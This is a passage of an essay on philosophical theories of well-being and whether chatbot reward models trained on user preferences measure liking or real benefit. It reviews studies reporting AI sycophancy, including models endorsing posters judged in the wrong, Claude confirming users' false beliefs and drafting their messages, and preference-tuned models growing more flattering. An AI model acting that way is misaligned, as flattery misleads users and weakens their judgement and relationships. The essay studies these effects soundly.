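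The first step does not entail subjectivism. A broken leg always belongs to a particular person, but whether it is broken does not depend on how that person feels about it. Sumner offers subjectivism as an explanation of subject-relativity, not a restatement of it, and he allows that the explanation "could turn out to be mistaken". An objectivist can therefore accept the first two steps and still reject subjectivism.

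The explanation has an obvious appeal. Even if playing the cello well is a fine thing, it doesn't follow that playing is good for the retired engineer, who has no interest in it. Something has to connect the value of playing to her. If she loved the cello, her love would be that connection, and it would also explain why playing was good for her but not for a neighbour who can't stand the sound.

Sumner defends the third step by elimination. He examines what he considers the best objective alternatives, those of Aristotle and the English philosopher G. E. Moore, and concludes that they fail. But he may have missed one. Bognar cites a paper in which Jyl Gentzler argues that even Plato's objective theory of goodness can account for subject-relativity. In a related argument, Sumner claims that there is a conceptual gap between a person's good and any moral or perfectionist standard. Badhwar replies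 in *Happiness* that this gap does not rule out an objective standard of well-being.

### Two definitions of "subjective"

The most detailed reply comes from Sobel (1997), a subjectivist. In *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, he finds Sumner's conclusion plausible but argues that Sumner treats two definitions of "subjective" as one. Sometimes Sumner calls a theory subjective if it implies that nothing can be good for me unless I favour it. At other times he calls a theory subjective if it makes welfare depend at least partly on attitudes, which means that an objective theory must leave attitudes out altogether.

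Sobel separates the definitions by imagining a "reasonable objectivist". This person accepts that which flavour of ice cream is better for me depends at least partly, and perhaps entirely, on which I prefer. But they hold that other things are good or bad for me whatever I think of them. Living in a seriously unequal relationship, for example, might be bad for someone who doesn't object to it. This person is an objectivist if "subjective" means that a favourable attitude is always necessary, but a subjectivist if it means only that attitudes sometimes matter.

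This ambiguity damages Sumner's argument, because the fourth step is true only of theories that leave attitudes out altogether. The reasonable objectivist can explain what connects a flavour to me exactly as Sumner would, by pointing to my preference. So even if the argument works, it rules out only theories on which attitudes never matter. To rule out the reasonable objectivist, Sumner would have to show that attitudes must explain every benefit, and Sobel doesn't find it obvious how the bare fact that my good is mine could show that.

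Sobel prefers the definition on which a favourable attitude is necessary, because it separates people who really disagree. But he thinks that subjectivists can't accept it as it stands. People often have to choose between two options they dislike, and one may still be better for them than the other. A subjectivist therefore has to consider preferences between options, and the definition becomes:

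If X is better for a person than Y, then that person prefers X to Y.

It follows that if someone prefers Y to X, X can't be better for them. Suppose that, for moral reasons, someone would rather see ten thousand acres of rainforest preserved than get an important promotion. Yet the promotion may well be better for them, which is why choosing the forest would be a sacrifice.

Subjectivists thus need a way to pick out the preferences that concern a person's own good. Sobel reviews attempts from John Stuart Mill onwards and finds none that succeeds. Mark Overvold's, the most systematic, counts only desires for outcomes that logically require the person to exist at the time. This excludes the desire for the forest to stand, since it could stand without the person who admires it. But it seems to include a person's desire to give one of their own kidneys to a stranger, which is hardly a desire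 for their own benefit.

Chatbot users have preferences of this kind too. Someone comparing two travel plans might pick the train for the sake of the climate, even though the flight would suit them better. A reward model would be trained only on the choice.

### The perfection is mine

Sumner thinks perfectionism is the objectivist's best hope of explaining subject-relativity without appealing to attitudes. Sobel thinks it succeeds in at least this. If my welfare consists in developing the excellences of my nature, it is mine because the nature being perfected is mine. Similarly, steady blood sugar is good for the insulin user rather than for the doctor because the user's body needs it.

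Sumner objects that excellence and welfare are different things, because people near the end of their lives can sensibly wonder whether their lives would have gone better for them if they had cared less about excellence. Sobel recognises this as a version of Moore's open-question argument, which holds that goodness is not identical to some other property if one can sensibly ask whether things with that property are good.

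Sumner's argument against perfectionism would also count against subjectivism, since people can just as sensibly wonder whether their lives would have gone better if they had spent less time pandering to their own attitudes. The argument is also unreliable in general, because people can sensibly wonder whether water is H₂O even though it is. Sobel suspects that Sumner's real complaint is that perfectionism is unbelievable, like a theory on which things are good for us to the extent that they are green. Sobel has some sympathy with this complaint, but thinks it is unlikely to move perfectionists, who find their theory deeply plausible.

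Still, the perfectionist's reply is incomplete. A tumour in my body is also mine, but that doesn't make it good for me. A perfectionist has to explain why developing a capacity benefits its owner, not just whose capacity it is. Subjectivists have a similar problem, as the rainforest example shows. My wish to save the forest is mine, but that isn't enough to make the saved forest good for me. Subject-relativity therefore gives neither side an advantage until one of them supplies the missing explanation.

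### Rosati and Fritzson on "good for"

Rosati (2007), in *Objectivism and Relational Good*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on what the person favours. She is answering Donald Regan, who follows Moore in doubting that "good for" makes sense. Regan argues that if a person's good depends on their own evaluation, as Sumner believes, then a life of trivial pursuits can be as valuable as Bach's, provided the person is as satisfied with it as Bach was with his. If it depends on excellence instead, Regan argues, then "good for Bach" seems to mean only that something good occurred in Bach's life.

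Rosati replies that Regan treats "good for Bach" as a combination of two separate ideas, "good" and "for Bach". She takes it to express a single relation between a thing and a person. A hammer can be good for driving nails without being both good in itself and "for driving nails". The claim about Bach is of a different kind, but it doesn't contain "good" as a separate part either.

Rosati thinks that what is good for a person matters because persons matter. It has to fit the person, whom she calls "the center of normative gravity", although the person may have to change before it does. A person's nature includes the capacity to run their own life. She thinks everyone has some reason to promote a person's good, but that we should ordinarily leave this to the person, partly because helping can undermine their autonomy.

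Her account gives objectivists the kind of connection Sumner asked for, but it is unfinished. She admits she has no especially interesting answer to what the value of persons consists in, which she calls one of the "million-dollar questions in ethics." It is also unclear how to decide what fits a person, since friendship may suit human beings in general without suiting the lonely user.

Fritzson starts from the other side and proposes a subjectivist analysis:

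X is good for a person A, relative to a subject S, insofar as S favours X for A's sake.

The person something is good for and the person whose attitudes make it good can be the same, but they don't have to be. Suppose Fritzson hopes, for Elisabeth's sake, that she wins a competition. He might lose this hope on learning that she doesn't care about winning. But if he would keep it whatever she wanted, then winning is good for her, relative to him. So even some subjectivists deny that what is good for a person must rest on that person's own attitudes, though they think it rests on somebody's.

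Fritzson also suggests that subjectivists can discount an attitude, such as Lonnie's craving for milk, that rests on a mistake about its object. If he favours Elisabeth's victory only because he mistakenly thinks the competition is the most prestigious in the sport, his favouring her victory doesn't make it good for her.

This analysis has a drawback. If the lonely user's sister wants the user to have friends, for the user's sake, and the user doesn't want any, Fritzson accepts that there is no further fact about which of them is right, just as there was none when the parents disagreed about their son. He also doesn't explain what it means to favour something for someone's sake. If it means favouring it because it is good for them, the analysis is circular. He uses "good for" more broadly than Sumner uses "welfare", since he thinks clearing a dead friend's name could be good for the friend.

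### The train to York

Aims seem to be better evidence for subjectivism than medicines are. Suppose a traveller at King's Cross station in London asks a chatbot which train to catch, when one is about to leave for York and another for Cambridge. She wants to reach York, so the York train is the right answer, but the Cambridge train would have been right if she had wanted to reach Cambridge. The right answer depends on what she wants, which can look like proof that her attitudes make the answer good.

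Fritzson distinguishes the features that a thing's value depends on, which philosophers call the supervenience base, from whatever confers the value, which he calls its constitutive ground. For a subjectivist, the York train is good for the traveller because of features such as its destination, but these features make it good only because someone favours the train for having them.

An objectivist can agree that the traveller's aim matters and treat it as one of her circumstances, like a patient's weight. They might hold, for instance, that people do well when they carry out worthwhile plans of their own, and that this is true of her whether or not she favours that standard. A subjectivist holds that her wanting to reach York is itself what makes getting there good for her.

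Suppose a theory holds that it is good for people to get what they want, and that this would be so even if nobody favoured their getting it. On Fritzson's classification, this theory is objectivist, even though only wants matter to it, because it gives the satisfaction of wants a value that no attitude confers. Both of Sumner's definitions would make it subjective. So a developer who says that a good response serves the user's aims hasn't yet committed to subjectivism or objectivism.

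In most conversations, the objectivist and the subjectivist recommend the same train, so it doesn't matter which of them is right. They disagree when someone knowingly pursues a bad aim. Suppose the traveller is going to the races at York to bet her rent money and, like the client who didn't mind losing his home, has thought it over and accepts the risk. Only the objectivist can say that the trip is bad for her, even though the chatbot named the right train for her purpose.

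### Disagreeing without a mistake

Sobel's reasonable objectivist thinks preference settles matters of taste. Many people believe that in such matters two people can disagree and both be right. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel says this happens when one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, Felicity thinks the opposite, and both know the paintings well.

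A short argument seems to show this is impossible. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake, even if nobody can find out which.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that each of them is talking only about herself, so that "Matisse is better" means "I prefer Matisse." But then they don't disagree, and neither can properly change her mind. Kölbel imagines believing on Monday that Matisse is better and concluding on Wednesday, after studying the paintings, that he isn't. Kölbel should then be able to say that his judgement on Monday was false, although it was true that he preferred Matisse at the time. He couldn't say this if the two claims meant the same thing.

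Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, finds the same problem with "fun" and "tasty". If John says "I'm a doctor", it is odd for Mary to reply "No, I'm not a doctor," because she isn't contradicting him. But if John says that the chili is tasty, Mary can naturally reply that it isn't. She can also answer "This is fun!" with "That's not true", which would make no sense if John had only expressed a feeling, as with "Whee!" And a man happily cataloguing his paper clips can call it fun while knowing that nobody else would enjoy it, so calling something fun isn't a claim about most people.

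Kölbel and Lasersohn reach similar solutions. John and Mary disagree about the same claim, but the claim can be true relative to John and false relative to Mary. Kölbel therefore revises the rule about mistakes, so that it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true from one's own perspective. Other philosophers reject the idea of faultless disagreement. They say that if the chili is tasty, anyone who judges that it isn't must be at fault, and that apparent cases of faultless disagreement aren't genuine.

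Personalised reward models don't depend on the outcome of this debate. A score r_u(x, y) is for a named user, so it resembles "fun for Mary" more than "fun". A joke can be better for Ann and worse for Ben without contradiction, and both facts can hold whoever is speaking. The debate would matter if one person called the joke simply "funny" and another "not funny", and a developer had to decide who was right.

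People make mistakes even in matters of taste. In another of Kölbel's examples, Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. Lasersohn observes that people defer to experts about the quality of a wine, but few would call a wine tasty if they disliked its taste. He declines to say whether "good" behaves like "tasty", so his account doesn't directly support the claim that the quality of a response is a matter of taste.

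### Taste, aims and insulin

The reasonable objectivist's position is a mixed view, unlike Badhwar's in how it combines the two elements. Badhwar holds that a good life must be both happy and worthwhile. For the reasonable objectivist, what a person likes settles some questions about what is good for them and is irrelevant to others. Philosophers disagree about what to call this position. Sobel counts it as objectivism, while Pallies uses "broadly subjectivist" for views on which some attitudes matter to well-being in their own right, even if other goods are objective.

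The mixed view needs a principle for deciding which questions are matters of taste. One possibility is that liking settles a question when enjoyment is the whole point, as it usually is with ice cream or a joke. An objectivist who lists enjoyment among the things that are good for people can accept this, but would say that the enjoyment is what benefits the person and the preference is only a sign of it. If someone prefers pistachio but would enjoy vanilla more, this objectivist must say that vanilla is better for them, and a subjectivist may disagree.

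On the mixed view, there are three kinds of reason why a feature might make a chatbot response better for one user than for another.

| Kind of reason | Example | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | A pun in a birthday rhyme, for someone who finds puns funny | The user comes to find puns tiresome |
| Aim | A four-line summary of a contract, for someone with two minutes before a meeting | The user wants to study the contract instead |
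| Neither taste nor aim | A warning about fasting on an unadjusted insulin dose | The user's treatment changes |

The same feature can fall into different rows, since a short answer may suit someone who likes plain style or someone who needs to leave. Someone who needs to leave can be wrong about which answer is better for them. They might pick the long summary because it looks thorough, and walk into the meeting before reaching the clause that matters. Jokes aren't always a matter of taste either, since a teacher might want one that helps pupils remember a formula.

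A subjectivist would move the insulin warning up a row in the table, because users want to stay well. But if the warning is also better for someone who doesn't care about staying well, like the man with depression, it is already in the right row.

Humour can be just as hard to place. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to insult them every evening, finds it very funny, and would still want it after thinking it over. A subjectivist can leave this in the top row with the puns. An objectivist who thinks that being treated as an inferior is bad for people, even when they don't mind, could reasonably move it to the bottom row. But they would first have to decide whether a chatbot's insults count as such treatment or are only a joke the user is in on.

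## Do users prefer responses that serve them worse?

Researchers can test whether people prefer responses that leave them worse off by a particular measure, though no experiment can show whether nightly insults are bad for a user who finds them funny. The meaning of the result depends on whose measure the researchers use.

Sometimes the response a user prefers is worse by the user's own aims. A student who wants to pass an exam, but prefers the explanation that leaves them less able to pass it, is making a mistake. So are shoppers who are happy with a chatbot's advice until they find out what they have bought. Almost any subjectivist can accept that people make such mistakes, except someone who holds the crudest version of the actual-preference view, on which the better response is whichever one the user likes more on reading it.

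In other cases, researchers judge responses by a standard the user may not share. Suppose a chatbot talks a man out of apologising to a brother he never wants to see again. A researcher who counts reconciliations will record a bad result, but the man may be glad. If he would still be glad after thinking it over, only an objectivist can say the response was worse for him.

### Felt and measured learning

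Learning is the easiest place to look for users who prefer responses that work against their own aims, because tests can measure what students learn and most students want to do well.

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. All the students had the usual teaching for 11 weeks, according to *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms learn more than they think* (Reuell, 2019). Then half of them, chosen at random, attended polished lectures while the other half worked on problems in groups, and at a later class the two halves swapped. Both methods covered the same content, and after each class the students took a 12-question test and filled in a survey.

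Students scored higher after the group work, but they felt they had learned more from the lectures. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, adds that two instructors each taught both ways, and that it made no difference which instructor a student had. They repeated the experiment the next semester, with the same result. Almost 150 students took part.

Students probably preferred the lectures because they mistook the lecturer's fluency for their own understanding and took the frustration of solving problems as a sign that they were learning little. Any student who wanted to learn physics and preferred the lectures for that reason was wrong about what served their own goal.

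The students also said that they enjoyed the lectures more, and they were not wrong about that. Logan McCarty, one of the two instructors, still lectures a good deal in another course, where he mainly wants to inspire people. He compares a lecture to watching Roger Federer, which can get someone excited about tennis without making them a good player. A student who wanted to be inspired had good reason to prefer the lectures.

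Deslauriers told Reuell that overall course evaluations went up in every Harvard course his team converted to active learning. If students come to prefer the method once they see their results, their earlier preference depended on a false belief about how much they were learning.

Later findings differ on how common the illusion is. In the survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, found that medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. These students already had a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning.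 If so, some users' ratings are better evidence of learning than others'.

### Practising with a chatbot

Students can misjudge a chatbot in the same way. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. After a teacher reviewed a topic, one group of classes practised with their textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and teachers' instructions to give hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam on the same kinds of problems without help.

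| Compared with the textbook group | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score | 17% lower | About the same |
| What students believed | That they had learned as much | That they had done better on the exam |

*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most students with GPT Base simply asked it for the answer. GPT Base was right only about half the time. According to the Hechinger Report, its method was wrong in 42% of cases and its arithmetic in 8%. The experiment used GPT-4 in 2023, and current models seldom get school mathematics wrong, so they may do less harm. But students who copy answers still miss out on practice, even when the answers are correct.

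Practice and exam marks both counted towards the students' grades, so asking for the answer helped their grades in practice but hurt them in the exam. A student who knowingly gave up exam marks for practice marks would not have made a mistake, given their own aims. The surveys suggest that few did so knowingly, since students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less. But the experiment didn't directly test preference, because no student chose between the two chatbots.

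Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether generative AI helps students learn. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from ALEKS, a commercial learning platform, and found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they built. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test they took without it, and kept a smaller lead a week later. They also enjoyed learning more, so enjoyment and benefit coincided in this study.

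How students used the AI seems to explain part of the difference. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains lasted for students who used it as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys in which 54% of college students in science and engineering use AI to support their own reasoning and 46% use it as a shortcut to answers. A chatbot that answers immediately could therefore serve one student well and another badly, even if both gave it the same rating.

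### Asking for truth and choosing errors

People can also misjudge accuracy, which many say they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 participants in the PRISM project wrote for an ideal AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

They then checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, but 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong figures or an invented book attributed to a real author, so a reader would have had to look up the claims to notice.

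Users who want the truth make a mistake by their own aims when they pick such an answer. We don't know whether these two users were among the 49%, and they may have chosen the answer for some other quality. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that training on choices like these could make models less truthful without users realising it. That is possible, but two cases are far too few to show how often it happens.

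Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and considered the accurate replies propaganda. The participants meant different things by truthfulness, with some wanting expert consensus and others wanting unpopular or censored views. But whether the vaccines are safe doesn't depend on which sources the user trusts. If the user wanted to know the answer, rejecting the accurate replies was a mistake by their own aims, even though they would have denied it.

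### Being told you are right

It is harder to say who loses when the advice is about a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts support. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

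Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such endorsement. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table compares participants who got sycophantic advice with those who did not.

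| | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real conflict study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault when writing to the other person after non-sycophantic advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. Yet people rated the sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that a person had written the reply changed the effect of sycophancy on their judgement.

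Different participants rated each kind of advice, so nobody compared the two side by side. The study also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery.

If a user doesn't apologise, the person they wronged is the most obvious loser. That is a good moral reason for a chatbot not to flatter, but it doesn't make the flattery worse for the user. An apology can even be a sacrifice, such as when someone admits a fault nobody would have discovered. On all three views of what is good for a user, a response can serve the user and wrong somebody else.

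The user also loses, by their own aims, if they wanted to keep the friendship and it ends because they didn't apologize. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the advice and did not follow the relationships. No outsider had judged the cases of the 800 people with real conflicts, so some of them may have been in the right, and for them the disapproving chatbot may have been the misleading one.

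The way participants described the advice is better evidence of a mistake. They often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Someone who asks whether they were in the wrong usually wants an honest verdict. If they value the answer because they think it is one, but the model would have sided with them regardless, they are mistaken about what they received.

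*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,400 US adults used a sycophantic, a challenging or a neutral AI, or none. It found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying over time, a harm that users reported themselves. This matters especially for a lonely user who has lost interest in other people. If the chatbot helped cause that indifference, it is weaker evidence that friendship was never good for them.

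### Handing over the decision

Experiments like these put people in situations that researchers designed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It used Claude models to detect "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

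Severe cases of each type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. However, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential. In one pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and users apparently sent them mostly unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held across subject areas, so a tendency to complain more about faulty code than about relationship advice doesn't fully explain it.

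When there were signs that harm had followed, ratings varied with the type of harm. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still had above-average ratings. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most went on believing what Claude had confirmed. But conversations in which users had acted against their values had ratings well below average. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". However, the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and users who complain to Claude about what happened are unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

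The users with false beliefs are a strong example of people making mistakes as judged by their own aims. Someone who confronts a neighbour over an imaginary plot would presumably not want to if they knew there was no plot. But most of the flagged conversations showed only a potential for harm. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated more cautious ones.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They don't think deference is bad in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and people who rely on satellite navigation have lost little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Suppose someone hates writing to their former partner about who collects the children, and is relieved to have Claude do it. A thumbs up from this person means they got what they wanted. To claim that the response served them worse,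 one would have to believe that people benefit from writing such messages themselves, even if they would rather not.

Not everyone wants to defer to an AI, and those who do may want to only sometimes. In the PRISM survey, 18% of participants objected to an AI that tries to influence its users, and many of them wanted it to leave decisions to people. On the night of a break-up, some of the same people might still ask a chatbot what to do.

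High ratings for such conversations need not produce a model that encourages them. Sharma and colleagues took 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude write 32 responses to each. They then picked the best using one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. It chose disempowering responses about as often as they occurred in the pool, so it neither favoured them, as users appeared to, nor discouraged them.

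### When people like what helps them

Researchers who study sycophancy look for cases where users' ratings don't match the benefits they get, so their results don't show how common such cases are. In other studies, ratings and benefits do match. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, from 2026, compared a goal-setting chatbot with a written questionnaire and a control group. When people rated how likely they were to recommend what they had used, the chatbot averaged 6.8, the questionnaire 5.5 and the control activity 4.7, though the chatbot's lead had shrunk two weeks later. The chatbot also helped people make progress towards their goals, apparently because they felt accountable to it. Since the goals were their own, this is evidence that people's immediate ratings can reflect how much something helps them by their own standards.

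How people feel is a large part of the benefit of emotional support, so their own reports are a sensible measure, though reports a month later are more informative than those at the end of a session. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helps people reconsider their beliefs about a break-up. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points among users and by 7.3 in the control group. According to *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a review of 32 trials found that chatbots relieved depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. Most of the trials stopped within eight weeks, so they could easily have missed a lasting benefit.

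A sceptic can also object that researchers choose which outcome counts as benefit. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to make up. If they had measured how well people slept that night, the flattering chatbot might have done better. Sharma and colleagues use an idea of empowerment that a user who likes to defer may not accept. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly says that long-term studies should specify what counts as a change for the worse, and why. It doubts that any single score can settle what is in a user's interests. It treats lower satisfaction with human relationships as something that users report, which isn't necessarily a change for the worse, since a person whose friends treat them badly might be right to find those friends less satisfying.

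The objection is fair to the sycophancy experiments, at least where they measured willingness to repair a relationship, but it is much weaker against the studies of learning. The Turkish students were wrong about how much they had learned and how well they had done, whether or not learning mathematics is good for anyone. Choosing a different outcome would change only how much their mistake mattered.

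### Which views the evidence strains

The results count most against the crude version of the actual-preference view, which implies that the physics lecture was the better class for a student who wanted to learn physics and preferred the lecture but learned less from it. A defender can reply that the student also preferred to learn, but must then explain why that preference should take priority over the preference for the lecture. The same problem arises with the novelist who asked for criticism but picked praise.

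The informed-preference view easily explains these cases. The students were missing a fact about their own learning and apparently changed their minds when they saw it, and the people who mistook flattery for an honest verdict were also missing a fact. The evidence also fits the needs-and-circumstances view, on which learning and true beliefs serve people's interests whatever they prefer. But it doesn't favour that view, because nearly all the clear mistakes are mistakes when judged by the user's own aims.

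The two views disagree only about people like the lonely user, who would keep their preference even on reflection. Some people in Sharma and colleagues' data called Claude "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and described themselves as its servants. Perhaps some of them would still want this after thinking it over with all the facts. An objectivist who believes that running one's own life is good for everyone would say the arrangement was still bad for them, while a subjectivist could say it was good for them. A thumbs up from them would be consistent with either view.

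## Can preference data show whether a reward model measures liking or benefit?

Neither one thumbs up nor thousands of choices can show whether a response served the user or only pleased them, because the reward model's score is a single sum of benefit and everything else that affects a choice.

### One choice rate, many explanations

Suppose that two things determine how strongly a user leans towards one response over another. One is how much better the response is for them. The other, which we can call bias, is anything else that sways the choice, such as flattery or a mistake about the facts. Then

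score difference = benefit difference + bias

If the insulin user picks the encouraging response over the cautious one 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score difference of 1. The table shows three of the many ways to get that difference.

| Benefit difference | Bias | Score difference | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

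In the first row, the user chooses the encouraging response because it is better for them. In the last row, it is worse for them, but their belief that fasting is harmless adds more to its appeal than the harm takes away. The reward model gives the same scores in every row. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains, the reward represents whatever aspects of a response the person was using when they chose.

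More choices from the same user only make the estimate of the sum more precise. With 100 choices, the margin of error around a score difference of 1 is about 0.44, and with 10,000 choices it is about 0.04. But even a sum of exactly 1 could come from many different pairs of numbers.

A defender of the actual-preference view can say that the bias is always zero, because the better response is whichever one the user prefers. Users' choices can't support this claim about what benefit is, because they would be the same if it were false. On the informed-preference view, bias is the effect of ignorance and poor reasoning, while on the needs-and-circumstances view it is whatever leads the user to choose against their interests.

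An independent measure of benefit would solve the problem. If we knew that the encouraging response was worse for the user by 1, the bias would have to be 2. We can't measure blood sugar in the units of a reward score, but knowing which response is better for the user is often enough. If the encouraging response is worse at all, the benefit difference is below zero, so the bias must be greater than 1.

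*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) solves a related problem by adding information that comparisons lack. Its reward model gives each response an average score and a spread, which allows for uncertainty about the score. Doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every choice rate the same, so comparisons alone can't determine these values. The paper adds labels for whether a response passes each of two fixed thresholds. If a response passes a threshold of 0 about 84% of the time and a threshold of 2 about 16% of the time, its average must be 1 and its spread 1. If the misinformed insulin user also supplied these labels, they would not reveal that user's bias.

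### Why watching for longer does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Even an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation can't work out what the person wants without assuming something about how the person turns wants into actions. For example, someone may always order fish because they love it and choose what they love, or because they hate it and choose what they hate.

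Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler explanation, doesn't help. The second explanation reverses both what the person wants and how they act on it, which makes it hardly any longer than the first. An explanation in which the person wants nothing and just orders fish may be even simpler.

Nobody takes these alternatives seriously, because we assume that people mostly choose food they like. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and compare their result to David Hume's point that nobody can infer what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. They hope to use the fact that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. In the fasting case, a developer could assume that people who take insulin don't want to faint. This is an excellent assumption, but the developer can't infer it from the data alone.

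Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, reach a similar conclusion about a user who keeps trying options and gradually settles on what seems to work. Suppose that a chatbot's advice works 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The advice then seems to work 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7). A user who judges accurately and gets advice that works 70% of the time would behave the same way. An observer could only guess which user was which, however long it watched the two users' choices.

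A bias like this makes every option look better, so the user can still find the best one. Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, can do more damage because, in the model, it can lead a user to stick with a worse option forever. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone could reveal it, but they prove that an observer can detect it by making the user's favoured option fail several times in a row. An accurate user then abandons the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The test can fail when the bias does not depend on the user's beliefs. It would also be hard to justify outside a simulation, since it means giving people bad results on purpose.

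### 530 people and four models

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) tested personalised models on the people whose preferences had trained them. For PRISM, 1,500 people had rated chatbot responses in 2023. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to judge four models without knowing which was which.

All four models were small or medium-sized versions of Llama. The first was the base model, with no PRISM training. The researchers tuned the second on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings with an added part learned separately for each user. They gave the fourth a written description of the user in its prompt.

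Each participant completed four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote a prompt and picked the best of four models' responses. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating out of 100, compared with base | Average length of first response |
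|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | 5.8 higher | 355 characters |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | 4.3 higher | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | 3.6 lower | 262 characters |

Pooled tuning raised the share of first choices by 6.5 percentage points, and individual tuning added another 3.3, a borderline statistically significant difference. After the full conversations, participants were about equally likely to rank either tuned model first, although they rated the individually tuned one about 1.5 points higher. Most of the gain therefore came from learning what people in general prefer.

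Participants also said which response felt most personalised to them, and in 79.4% of cases it was the one they liked best. Responses from the model with pooled tuning felt more personalised than those from the model given a description of the user, even though the pooled model had no information about the individual. People may feel that a response they like was meant for them. The poor result for descriptions may not apply to today's best models, since Kirk and colleagues used small models and simple prompts, and the short responses explain much of the penalty.

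Tuning also changed how the models behaved. GPT-5.4 graded the responses on several traits from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.46 higher for specificity, 0.50 higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool). Among responses of equal length, people's ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for sycophancy and 1.1 points higher for relationship-seeking.

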